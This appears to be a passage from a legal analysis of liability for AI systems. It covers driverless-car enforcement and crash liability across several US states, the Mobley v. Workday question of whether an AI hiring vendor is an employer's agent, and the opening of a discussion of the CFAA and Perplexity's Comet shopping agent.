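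Once the DMV has the notice, it can demand far more evidence than a traffic court usually sees, including camera footage, the car's speed and acceleration, the system's braking and steering commands, and recordings of the stop. The department can also ask whether other cars in the fleet have done the same thing and which software version was running.

A notice carries no fine. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, it does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can still dispute that the violation happened. The DMV's rules set no number of notices that leads to action against a fleet, whereas a human driver in California who collects four points in 12 months is presumed to be a negligent operator and can lose their licence. The department does not appear to have published how many notices police have issued, so it is hard to tell whether officers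 are using them.

California has also done this without deciding who the driver is. The statute describes a violation "by an autonomous vehicle", and the notice goes to the manufacturer, a term that includes a company like Waymo that installs its system in other firms' cars. The software has no legal role, and the company is responsible for the driving as the permit holder. The main sanctions are those the DMV can attach to the permit.

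The DMV can reduce the number of cars, exclude certain roads or weather, shorten the hours of operation, or require a human in each car. It can also suspend or revoke the permit. Normally it must give 30 days' written notice of a suspension or revocation, but it can act at once if the cars pose an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an officer the director appoints from the department's own staff, makes the decision.

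### The freeway order

The DMV used its emergency power against Waymo in November 2026. The problems began in May, when Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year.

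On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. A spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed an imminent hazard because they kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present" (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for carrying the public and one for testing.

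Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and that the cars had not hit anything. But it stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. The company had offered these rides in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on ordinary streets continue.

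A ticket could not have restricted the whole fleet. If police fine three human drivers for entering a closed lane, other drivers will still make the same mistake the next day. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them, and it makes sense to restrict them together. The order was also fairly well targeted, because the DMV barred the cars only from the type of road where the problem had appeared. Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, it is an average over all kinds of driving and does not show that the cars are safe around people repairing a freeway at night.

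The order also shows a limit of permit powers. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after the May incidents, and Waymo had taken corrective action, but the cars kept entering construction zones. The department now wants proof that the system can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has not said when it will decide. It will have to judge how well the software drives, which the states avoided doing when they exempted software from the driving test.

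### Whether permits can replace tickets

The DMV can end dangerous driving by suspending permits. In October 2023 it suspended both driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The DMV said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A California State Assembly paper still lists both permits as lost, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in 2024.

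They are much less useful for the San Bruno U-turn. The DMV could hardly take a fleet off the road because one car turned illegally, and it has no smaller penalty comparable to a fine. A notice about such a violation mainly provides information, which may help the department notice a pattern or the company's engineers fix the fault. If neither acts on it, nothing happens to the company, whereas a human driver who made the same turn in front of the police would probably be fined.

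Ordinary traffic fines were set for individual motorists, and the parking tickets suggest that they would make no difference to a company of Waymo's size. A legislature could set larger fines for companies or increase them each time the same fault recurs. The notices would make such increases easy to apply, because the DMV can ask for the software version and find out whether the company had already tried to fix the problem.

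A ticket also lets a driver go to court, where someone outside the police and the licensing agency decides whether the violation happened. California's notices don't lead to such a decision. A company can contest a notice, and it can have a hearing if it loses part of its permit, but the DMV runs that hearing and decides about the permit. If the DMV takes no action, nobody rules on whether the car broke the law. As a result, the public learns less about how the cars drive. It is also a little unfair to the company, which may face many allegations with no obvious way to clear its name.

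California has now brought back a monetary penalty for obstructing emergency responders, after driverless cars repeatedly got in the way of fire engines and ambulances. Since July, the DMV's rules have already required companies to answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds and, when officials ask, direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Senate Bill 1246 adds local penalties of up to $10,000 from 2028 when a driverless car obstructs responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

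The maximum fine is nearly 90 times the average parking ticket. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) confirms that the company pays it, so no one will have to decide who was driving. However, the half-hour threshold is a very long time for a fire engine to wait, and a car that blocked one for 25 minutes would apparently escape this penalty. The only sanction would then again be action against the permit, if the DMV thought the incident serious enough.

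## Crashes: why the driver for traffic law is not always the one who pays

A traffic fine goes to the government, so it doesn't compensate a cyclist with a broken leg. To recover medical bills and lost wages, the cyclist has to show that someone with money is legally liable. American law offers two main ways to do this.

The usual claim against a driver is negligence. The injured person must prove that the driver owed them a duty of care, drove less carefully than a reasonable person would, and caused the injury by doing so. This is often easy to prove. If two witnesses saw the driver run a red light, that is strong evidence of carelessness, and in some states it settles the question.

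The claim against a manufacturer is usually product liability. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be a fault in one item, a bad design that every item shares, or a missing warning. The claimant often doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but proving a bad design usually means showing that a safer one was feasible. With driving software, that requires engineers who can study the vendor's logs and code, so few lawyers would take a case over a broken wrist and a damaged bicycle.

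A statute that makes the ADS the driver can therefore leave an injured person worse off. The cheaper claim is then against software, which has no assets, and the only claim against a company that can pay may be the more expensive one. Making the ADS a legal person would not fix this by itself, because a judgment against a person who owns nothing is worthless. When Tennessee added "an engaged ADS" to the definition of "person" in its motor vehicle code, The Drive's *Automated Driving Systems Are Considered People in Tennessee* asked who would pay if the system was at fault, which the definition did not specify. The definition is also in tension with Tennessee's 2026 law excluding AI from the word "person" throughout the state code.

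### Tennessee's conditional driver

Most deeming clauses for driverless cars cover only traffic law, but Tennessee's section 55-30-106 also covers crashes. Under the Tennessee Code's *Liability for accidents involving an ADS-operated vehicle* (2018), the automated driving system (ADS) "shall be considered the driver or operator" when a court decides whether the vehicle's owner or lessee is liable for a death, an injury or property damage. This applies only if the system was fully engaged, "operated reasonably", and used as the manufacturer's instructions and warnings require. *Tenn. Code Ann. § 55-30-106* had the same wording in 2026.

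The clause mainly protects owners. An owner who was in the back seat or at home can argue that the software was driving and that they should not be liable for its mistakes. But the clause does not make the manufacturer liable instead, and the same section leaves product liability law unchanged, so an injured person has one fewer possible defendant.

The phrase "operated reasonably" is hard to interpret. If it describes how the software drove, owners lose their protection whenever the software drives badly, which is when they need it. It makes more sense as a condition that the human use the system only where it is designed to work and heed its warnings. Even then the wording is odd, because the ADS is supposed to be the operator, but the phrase seems to treat someone else as operating it. The clause also leaves open who must prove that the conditions were met.

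Another sentence in the section provides that nothing in the chapter alters common-law liability. Read literally, this would cancel the owner's protection whenever the common law would have treated the owner as the driver. A court would probably avoid that result by using the clause to determine who was driving and ordinary law to determine what follows from that.

### One crash in two states

Suppose a company builds a driverless car and a family owns it. The car is taking their daughter to school when it turns left across the path of a cyclist and breaks his leg.

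In Tennessee, the cyclist can't sue the software. He can sue the family, but they will reply that the ADS was the driver. If they ignored a warning to clean a sensor, that defence fails, but the cyclist must still show that ignoring the warning was careless and caused the crash. If the family did everything right, he probably has only a product liability claim against the manufacturer or the vendor.

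In 2017, Texas made the owner of the driving system the operator "solely" for traffic law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, instead makes the ADS itself the operator, "including for purposes of assessing compliance" with traffic law. Any ticket goes to the vehicle's owner or, if the car runs under a state authorisation, to the company holding that authorisation. The family would therefore get the ticket for the bad turn, as they would in North Carolina. The same is true in Tennessee, where an April 2026 law sends such tickets to the registered owner, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 2253* (2026).

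The Texas act does not specify who pays the cyclist. The family could argue that the word "including" makes the ADS the operator for other purposes too, so they were not driving. The cyclist could reply that the legislature made owners responsible for the car's violations and must have wanted them to be responsible for injuries too. I would expect a court to find the family's argument stronger, because the provision on owners covers only citations.

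Hopper's *H.B. No. 5117*, introduced in the same year, would have settled the question by treating the manufacturer of the driving system as the operator "solely for the purpose of determining liability in the event of a collision". The cyclist could then have sued the manufacturer as if it were a careless driver, and would have had to prove only that the car turned badly, not that its design was flawed. The act that passed has no such clause.

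The act requires the car, a person acting on its behalf or any human driver to follow the ordinary rules on stopping and exchanging information after a collision. Although this duty applies to the car too, only a person or a company can be punished if nobody complies.

If the car is a robotaxi, one company may be the owner, the authorisation holder and the vendor. The cyclist then knows whom to sue, but he still has to choose a claim. He could allege that the company itself was negligent, for example by sending cars onto roads it knew the software handled poorly.

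### Utah's payment without fault

Utah treats the ADS as the operator for traffic law, but since May, the Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026) has let a person injured by a car that was driving itself recover damages from its registered owner or whoever dispatched it. The claimant has to prove only that the system was engaged and was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count, and doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect.

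The total is capped at $100,000, including legal costs, and anyone who accepts it gives up every other civil claim over the crash. That is a good deal for the cyclist if his leg heals well, but someone with $400,000 in hospital bills would have to consider suing the manufacturer or developer instead.

That claim is now very hard to win. The act bars negligence claims against manufacturers and developers over driverless operation. A claimant who alleges a defect in how the system drives must show both that a feasible alternative design existed and that the system causes more injuries "at scale and in the aggregate" than humans doing a similar task. A company also has a complete defence if its system reduces injuries overall.

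If Waymo is right that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a person hit by a Waymo would almost certainly lose a defect claim in Utah, however badly the car drove that day. A human driver, by contrast, has to pay for hitting a cyclist even after 30 years of safe driving.

One reasonable argument for the Utah rule is that if driverless cars really are safer, large verdicts could keep them off the road and lead to more injuries overall. The sponsor, Kirk Cullimore, told a House committee that the cars were coming and that the state was trying to establish "what that liability framework looks like" (KPCW, 2026). But a fleet can be safer than humans on average and still have a fault that its developer could cheaply fix, and the aggregate test removes much of the financial pressure to fix it. The liability provisions expire in July 2030 unless legislators renew them.

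### What compulsory insurance covers

Requiring insurance may not solve the problem of a driver with no money, because ordinary liability insurance pays only what the insured person legally owes. If Tennessee's clause means that the family owes the cyclist nothing, their insurer may owe him nothing either. Utah's rule works better with insurance because it makes the owner liable, which gives the insurer a liability to cover. Britain avoids this problem by having the insurer pay the victim first and later recover the money from whoever was at fault.

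The amount of cover matters too. Tennessee at first required $5 million per incident for cars with no human driver inside. According to the text on FindLaw, current to January 2024, this requirement ended on 1 July 2021. Unless legislators have replaced it, the ordinary minimum applies, which is too low to cover many stays in intensive care. The State of Tennessee's *Financial Responsibility Laws* puts that minimum at $25,000 for each person injured or killed, up to $50,000 per accident, plus $25,000 for property.

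Texas requires driverless cars to carry at least as much insurance as other vehicles of their type must carry. For ride-hailing, the Texas Insurance Code's *Insurance for Transportation Network Company Drivers* defines a driver as an "individual" but deems an automated vehicle to be a driver for the insurance requirements. The state's transportation code instead treats the software, not the whole car, as the operator.

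The second assignment is useful in practice because it applies insurance minimums that already existed for drivers who work through an app. A car needs $1 million of cover from the time it accepts a ride until the last passenger gets out. While it waits for a request, the minimum drops to $50,000 for each person injured or killed and $100,000 per incident, plus $25,000 for property. A pedestrian's injuries are just as expensive while the car is waiting, so a robotaxi company that carried only the minimum would leave people hit during that time with much less protection, although a large company could still pay a judgment from its own funds.

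### Whether the nearest human takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. Three well-known crashes give some idea of how often the law assigns blame this way.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was behind the wheel and told police she had not seen Herzberg before the collision. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). LAist reports that the conviction was for an "undesignated felony", which a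 court could later reclassify as a misdemeanour.

Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the main cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, as Motor Authority reported. The board also found that Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its backup drivers contributed to the crash. Vasquez shared the blame because watching the road was her job, but Uber had designed a system that depended on a person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving. She was the only one convicted of a crime, though Uber paid Herzberg's family in a civil settlement.

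A Florida jury held both the driver and Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot requires human supervision, so McGee was plainly the driver. Tesla argued that it never meant the system to replace a driver's attention, though the law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that the company's descriptions of Autopilot made bold claims.

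In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million.

McGee took most of the blame, but Tesla owed far more money. His share of the compensation would be about $86 million, which hardly any driver could pay. Blaming the nearest human can therefore hurt victims too, because in a state where each party pays only its own share, victims may never collect the driver's part.

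The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The result is not final, because Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and summarises a brief from business groups, which argue that the verdict would expand product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt non-standard features. They also call the punitive damages excessive.

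When a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, there was no human in the car to blame. The car stopped, but its system did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The federal penalties that followed were for Cruise's reporting of the crash. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees tried to show NHTSA a video the next morning, but the part showing the dragging did not play. Cruise's written report that afternoon omitted the dragging. The company gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash.

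Cruise admitted providing a false record to influence the investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that the company cooperated, ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually. NHTSA had already imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). Federal rules placed the duty to report directly on the company, so nobody had to decide who was driving. The employees whom Cruise identified as responsible no longer work there.

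Elish's description therefore fits the criminal case much better than the other two. One likely reason is that crimes such as endangerment depend on a person's state of mind. When hundreds of people at a company have worked on the software, it is harder to prove that anyone there was reckless than to prove that one backup driver was not watching the road. A civil jury can divide responsibility without finding a single culprit, and a reporting rule can name the company in advance.

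Even when no human is driving, a car's owner may still have to pay for a crash. In Utah, a family that owns a driverless car can now owe up to $100,000 for a crash they could not have prevented.

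## Hiring: when an AI vendor is the employer's agent but not an employment agency

State legislators have usually decided who holds each legal role when a car drives itself. Congress has passed no similar law for software that screens job applicants, so a federal judge in California has had to apply definitions that Congress wrote decades before such software existed.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, but none of the employers he had applied to, for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and experience in IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and has been rejected every time. He submitted one application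 at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

### Two roles in the same statutes

Mobley relies mainly on three federal statutes: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex among other things; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Each forbids discrimination by an "employer" and, separately, by an "employment agency".

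The term "employer" covers a business with at least 15 employees, or 20 under the age statute, as well as "any agent of" such a business. An employment agency is anyone who regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer". Title VII and the disability statute also count those who find jobs for workers as employment agencies.

The two roles carry different duties. For example, an employment agency must not refuse to refer someone because of race, while an employer must not refuse to hire someone because of race. An employer's agent takes on the employer's duties, so a vendor can hold that role without being an employment agency. But a vendor that screens applicants for a ten-person firm is not an employer's agent under these statutes, because the firm is too small to be an "employer".

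### The July 2024 ruling

Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in January 2024 but let him file a new one, which could call Workday an agent or an "indirect employer", as Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains. In April the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the three statutes, filed a brief supporting him, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

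Judge Lin issued her main ruling on 12 July in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). She held that Workday was not an employment agency, because to "procure" employees means to find them, and Mobley had found the jobs himself on sites such as LinkedIn. He encountered Workday only after he clicked a link to apply.

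The court let the agent theory proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday a task they traditionally do themselves, rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview. Federal appeals courts elsewhere had already held companies directly liable for functions that employers delegated to them. In *Spirt* (1982), for example, the company ran a retirement plan and used mortality tables that gave women lower benefits. Judge Lin pointed out that, under Workday's argument, this company could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculations.

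The judge treated Workday, not its software, as the employer's agent. Her wording sometimes blurs this, for instance when she compares delegating to "an automated agent" with delegating to a human. But the defendant is the corporation, which allegedly uses the software to do the work. Utah's traffic law, by contrast, makes the driving system itself the operator. Unlike its software, Workday can pay a judgment, and it can also change how the tools work.

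During the hearing, Judge Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they have not discriminated intentionally. Unless the law covers the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, and she called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". The gap is narrower than it sounds, because applicants could still sue the employers for disparate impact. That claim concerns practices that look neutral but disproportionately exclude a protected group, and it doesn't require intent. But applicants would first have to discover the problem, and then sue many employers, each of which may have rejected them only once.

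Mobley's own remaining claims are also for disparate impact. Judge Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. At that stage she had to assume his factual allegations were true. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that Workday is in fact its customers' agent.

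### Whether applicants can sue the agent

Workday's main objection to the theory itself relies on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Judge Lin, held that individual supervisors are not liable as agents under Title VII or the age statute. Workday reads the decision to mean that the words "any agent" make employers liable for their agents' actions but do not make the agents themselves liable.

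Judge Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late, and rejected it anyway. The Ninth Circuit had not wanted to impose liability on individuals with limited resources. It also thought suing supervisors was unnecessary, because an employer that had to pay for their discrimination would soon stop it. Workday is a large company, and Mobley had not alleged that customers tightly controlled its tools.

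These distinctions are sensible, but the statutes use the same two words, "any agent," for a supervisor and a vendor. If the case reaches the Ninth Circuit, Workday can ask how that phrase could include a software company and exclude a human manager. The Supreme Court has allowed "employees" to mean different things in different sections of Title VII, but giving one phrase in one definition two meanings is harder. But other appeals courts have been willing to hold companies liable as agents, as in *Spirt* and similar decisions.

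### From one applicant to 15,000

On 27 January 2025 the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. In April an executive order made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies. Mobley could no longer expect much help from the government, but he could still sue under the statutes without it.

On 16 May Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the test as a "low bar". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it is the first of two steps, and a defendant usually asks the court to reconsider once both sides have exchanged evidence. In July Judge Lin added features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before, to the collective action.

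The number most often attached to the collective, 1.1 billion, counts applications that employers received. In its brief opposing the collective, Workday (2025) cited a declaration that its customers had received more than 1.1 billion applications through its recruiting software between 2020 and 2024. The same paragraph says that, on Mobley's allegations, employers would have rejected around 1.1 billion applications. The second figure seems to be extrapolated from his 2023 estimates of 266 million applications and 24 million job offers, which Workday used to argue that the collective would be unmanageable. Both figures count applications rather than people, and some applicants applied hundreds of times. Neither figure shows how many applicants were over 40 or how many the AI features scored.

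In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three named plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination, and claims under California law. Judge Lin dismissed parts of the new complaint on 6 March 2026 and allowed the plaintiffs to fix them. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, concluded that the order changed little and that the case would continue.

On 27 March, the plaintiffs filed their third amended complaint and Workday asked for permission to appeal before the end of the case. Workday again argued that the age statute does not let job applicants, as opposed to existing employees, sue for disparate impact. Two appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. If the Ninth Circuit agreed, the age collective action would end, but the plaintiffs could still use the agent theory under the other statutes. The case has continued before Judge Lin.

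By September the plaintiffs were also seeking to represent classes of applicants (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the collective's members. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

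Workday also says that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail anyway. Mobley's estimates for 2023 imply about one offer for every 11 applications, so rejections from either group prove little. It would be more useful to compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off.

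The same estimates show roughly how unusual Mobley's experience was. An applicant with average chances would expect about nine offers from 100 applications and would very rarely get none. But Workday says that at his deposition Mobley could document or recall only 20 of his applications, and an average applicant would get no offers from 20 applications about 15% of the time.

### Control over software that employers cannot inspect

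A legal agent works under its principal's control. In July 2024, however, Judge Lin asked what function employers had delegated to Workday, not whether they controlled it, and she used the lack of tight control over Workday's tools to distinguish *Miller*. If employers don't control how Workday screens applicants, it is hard to see why Workday is their agent.

Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that two recent changes do little to weaken the theory that an AI vendor can be an employer's agent. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to federal agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, and the EEOC then withdrew its guidance. But Congress did not define "agent" in these statutes, and the Court held in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992) that an undefined common-law term normally keeps its common-law meaning. Chang therefore bases the theory on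 the common law rather than on the EEOC's interpretation. Judge Lin had not relied on the guidance for the agent theory either. However, the common-law definition includes control, so Chang's defence makes it necessary to prove the hardest element.

An employer cannot inspect the rules inside Workday's model or supervise it as it assesses each application. Chang accepts that, read formally, control is missing, but argues that a principal needs only the right to control, even if it rarely uses it. The employer can reconfigure a feature, switch it off, audit the results, overrule a decision or end the contract. Chang calls this "functional control inversion", because the employer keeps these powers while the vendor's software does the screening. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* offers some support, since it recognises that someone can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control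 their professional judgement. For example, a lawyer is a client's agent even if the client does not understand the lawyer's reasoning.

Some of these powers are much better evidence of agency than others. The power to end a contract with Workday proves little, because a restaurant can also stop buying from its fish supplier, and the supplier isn't its agent. Under the *Restatement*, a principal can also give instructions while the work is under way, which most customers can't do. An employer does something similar when it changes what the software looks for halfway through a recruitment round, or reinstates an applicant the software rejected. The argument for agency is therefore stronger where employers can adjust the scoring than where they can only turn it on or off.

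In its 2025 brief, Workday stressed that customers can "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features and choose their own hiring criteria. The company wanted to show that employers make the decisions, but its argument also supplies some of the evidence for control. The more control employers have, the easier it is to satisfy that part of the definition.

A vendor could also argue that it is an independent contractor because its customers neither direct nor monitor how its model works. Chang replies that a label in a contract does not decide the matter. That is right, but the vendor might in fact be an independent contractor. Two appeals court decisions that Chang cites offer a better reply. They require detailed control over how the work is done only for an agent to count as an employee, and minimal control is enough for agency. An independent contractor can therefore be an agent, as outside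 lawyers usually are.

A more serious objection is that Workday merely supplies a tool. In 2025 Workday denied that it acts on employers' behalf, which Chang treats as uncontested. It compared its recruiting software to Microsoft Word, a product customers buy "off the shelf", and denied that it performs any service for them. If Workday is right, the employer does its own screening with software it has bought, and control over the vendor is irrelevant.

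Because the *Restatement* treats a program as its user's instrument, a court would have to decide who is using the screening program. The employer chooses the settings and sees the results. But the plaintiffs now allege that Workday maintains and controls the tools from its California headquarters and carries out the screening there. If they can prove this, the comparison with a word processor is weak, because a company that supplies a word processor doesn't also do its customers' writing.

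### Between a spreadsheet and a scoring tool

Judge Lin gave two examples of software companies that are not agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company has taken no part in the decision. Neither has an email provider whose customer uses it to send rejections. Chang adds the example of a vendor that supplies a database of candidates without scoring or filtering them. At the other extreme, a vendor's tool scores applicants with the vendor's own model and rejects the weakest before anyone at the employer sees them.

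Automation alone does not make a vendor an agent. Workday says that a customer can set its software to reject anyone unwilling to relocate and to send the email immediately. The employer made that decision, and the software applies it much as a spreadsheet would. Such a rule would work just as quickly as a model, which weakens some of Mobley's evidence. Judge Lin inferred from Mobley's night-time rejections that the decisions were automated, and Chang says that rejections within minutes confirm that Workday's software acts autonomously. The timing suggests that no human reviewed the application, but it does not show whether the employer's rule or Workday's model rejected it.

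Rankings are the hardest case. HiredScore's features produce recommendations that a recruiter later reviews. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendations, but generally not if recruiters weigh them as one consideration among several. This test is realistic, because a recruiter who receives 1,000 applications and opens only the 50 with the highest scores has let the software reject the other 950.

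However, Chang's test also helps Workday. The same feature could make the company an agent at one employer and not at the next, depending on how recruiters use it. Workday argued in November that a court could judge agency only job by job, which would make it very difficult to try thousands of claims together. Judge Lin's July 2025 order uses a simpler test for the collective. Workday can exclude a customer by showing that the customer received no scores or rankings, or never used the AI features to score or screen candidates. The collective may therefore include applicants to employers whose recruiters only occasionally looked at a score.

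How a vendor delivers its model could also matter. Chang argues that a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is not the agent of an employer that runs it, because the two have no agreement. The employer would still be liable for discrimination, but a rejected applicant would have a claim against the developer only if the developer had run the model as a service.

Applicants who sued another vendor, Eightfold, in January 2026 relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law instead of the agent theory. Chang thinks they did so because Eightfold's software only makes recommendations. Both statutes regulate companies that compile reports about people, so the plaintiffs don't have to show that Eightfold took over the employer's decision.

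### California's definition of "agent"

Since October 2025, regulations under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act have defined an agent as any person who acts on an employer's behalf to exercise "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", even if they do so "in whole or in part through the use of an automated decision system". The agent is therefore the person or company using the software, such as an AI vendor, and not the software itself.

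The definition does not mention control, so applicants may be able to avoid the hardest part of the federal argument. They still have to show that the vendor acts on the employer's behalf, and Workday can again argue that it only sells a tool.

The federal ruling, the California rule and the plaintiffs' latest complaint all support the same theory, but they are less independent than Chang thinks. California finished its rule after Judge Lin's 2024 order and used similar language, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had good reason to adopt a theory that had already succeeded.

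On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin let the California claims proceed. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. She disagreed, relying on *Raines* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own actions. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also found a sufficient connection to California, even though some applicants live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from its headquarters in the state.

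California's law may therefore protect applicants across the country when the vendor operates from California. Someone in Ohio who applies to an Ohio company could have a claim under that law against Workday, but perhaps not against a vendor that builds and runs the same kind of tool in Texas.

### Who could detect the discrimination

Even if Workday is an agent, it may have trouble checking whether it is meeting its duties. It says its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' personal data and that it has no automated way to work out their ages. Employers have the applications but cannot inspect the model, and applicants usually have only a rejection email. A tool could therefore disadvantage older people for years without anyone noticing, which would be an oversight gap even though the law had named a role holder.

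A vendor can test its model on sample applications before release and negotiate contracts that give it anonymised results by age, race and sex. If vendors are liable for disparate impact, they have a good reason to do both.

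## Computer access: is it the user, the agent or the developer who enters?

In *Mobley*, a trial judge found that the vendor of hiring software could be an employer's legal agent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on another company whose AI does work for its customers. It decided that probably only the customers were entering a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The rulings don't conflict, because they concern different roles. The CFAA covers "whoever" enters a computer, whether or not they act for someone else.

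The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information by doing so. Congress wrote the first version in 1984 for government and financial systems, but the statute now covers practically any computer connected to the internet. A first offence of this kind carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for financial gain. The victim can also sue if the violation cost at least $5,000 within a year.

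A court therefore has to decide who accessed the computer and whether that person had permission. When a human hacker types the commands, it is obvious who accessed the computer, and judges have spent most of their effort on the question of permission. Identifying who accessed it is harder when a customer makes a request, software on the customer's laptop clicks, and a company's servers work out where to click.

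### How Comet shops on Amazon

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) describes how the Assistant works. Suppose a user who has logged in to Amazon asks for a blender under $50. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click on the search box. The browser follows the instruction, Amazon sends a new page, and the cycle repeats.

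Perplexity's servers process Amazon's pages and determine the next step, but only the browser contacts Amazon. The court took its clearest account of this from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with four other organisations in support of Perplexity.

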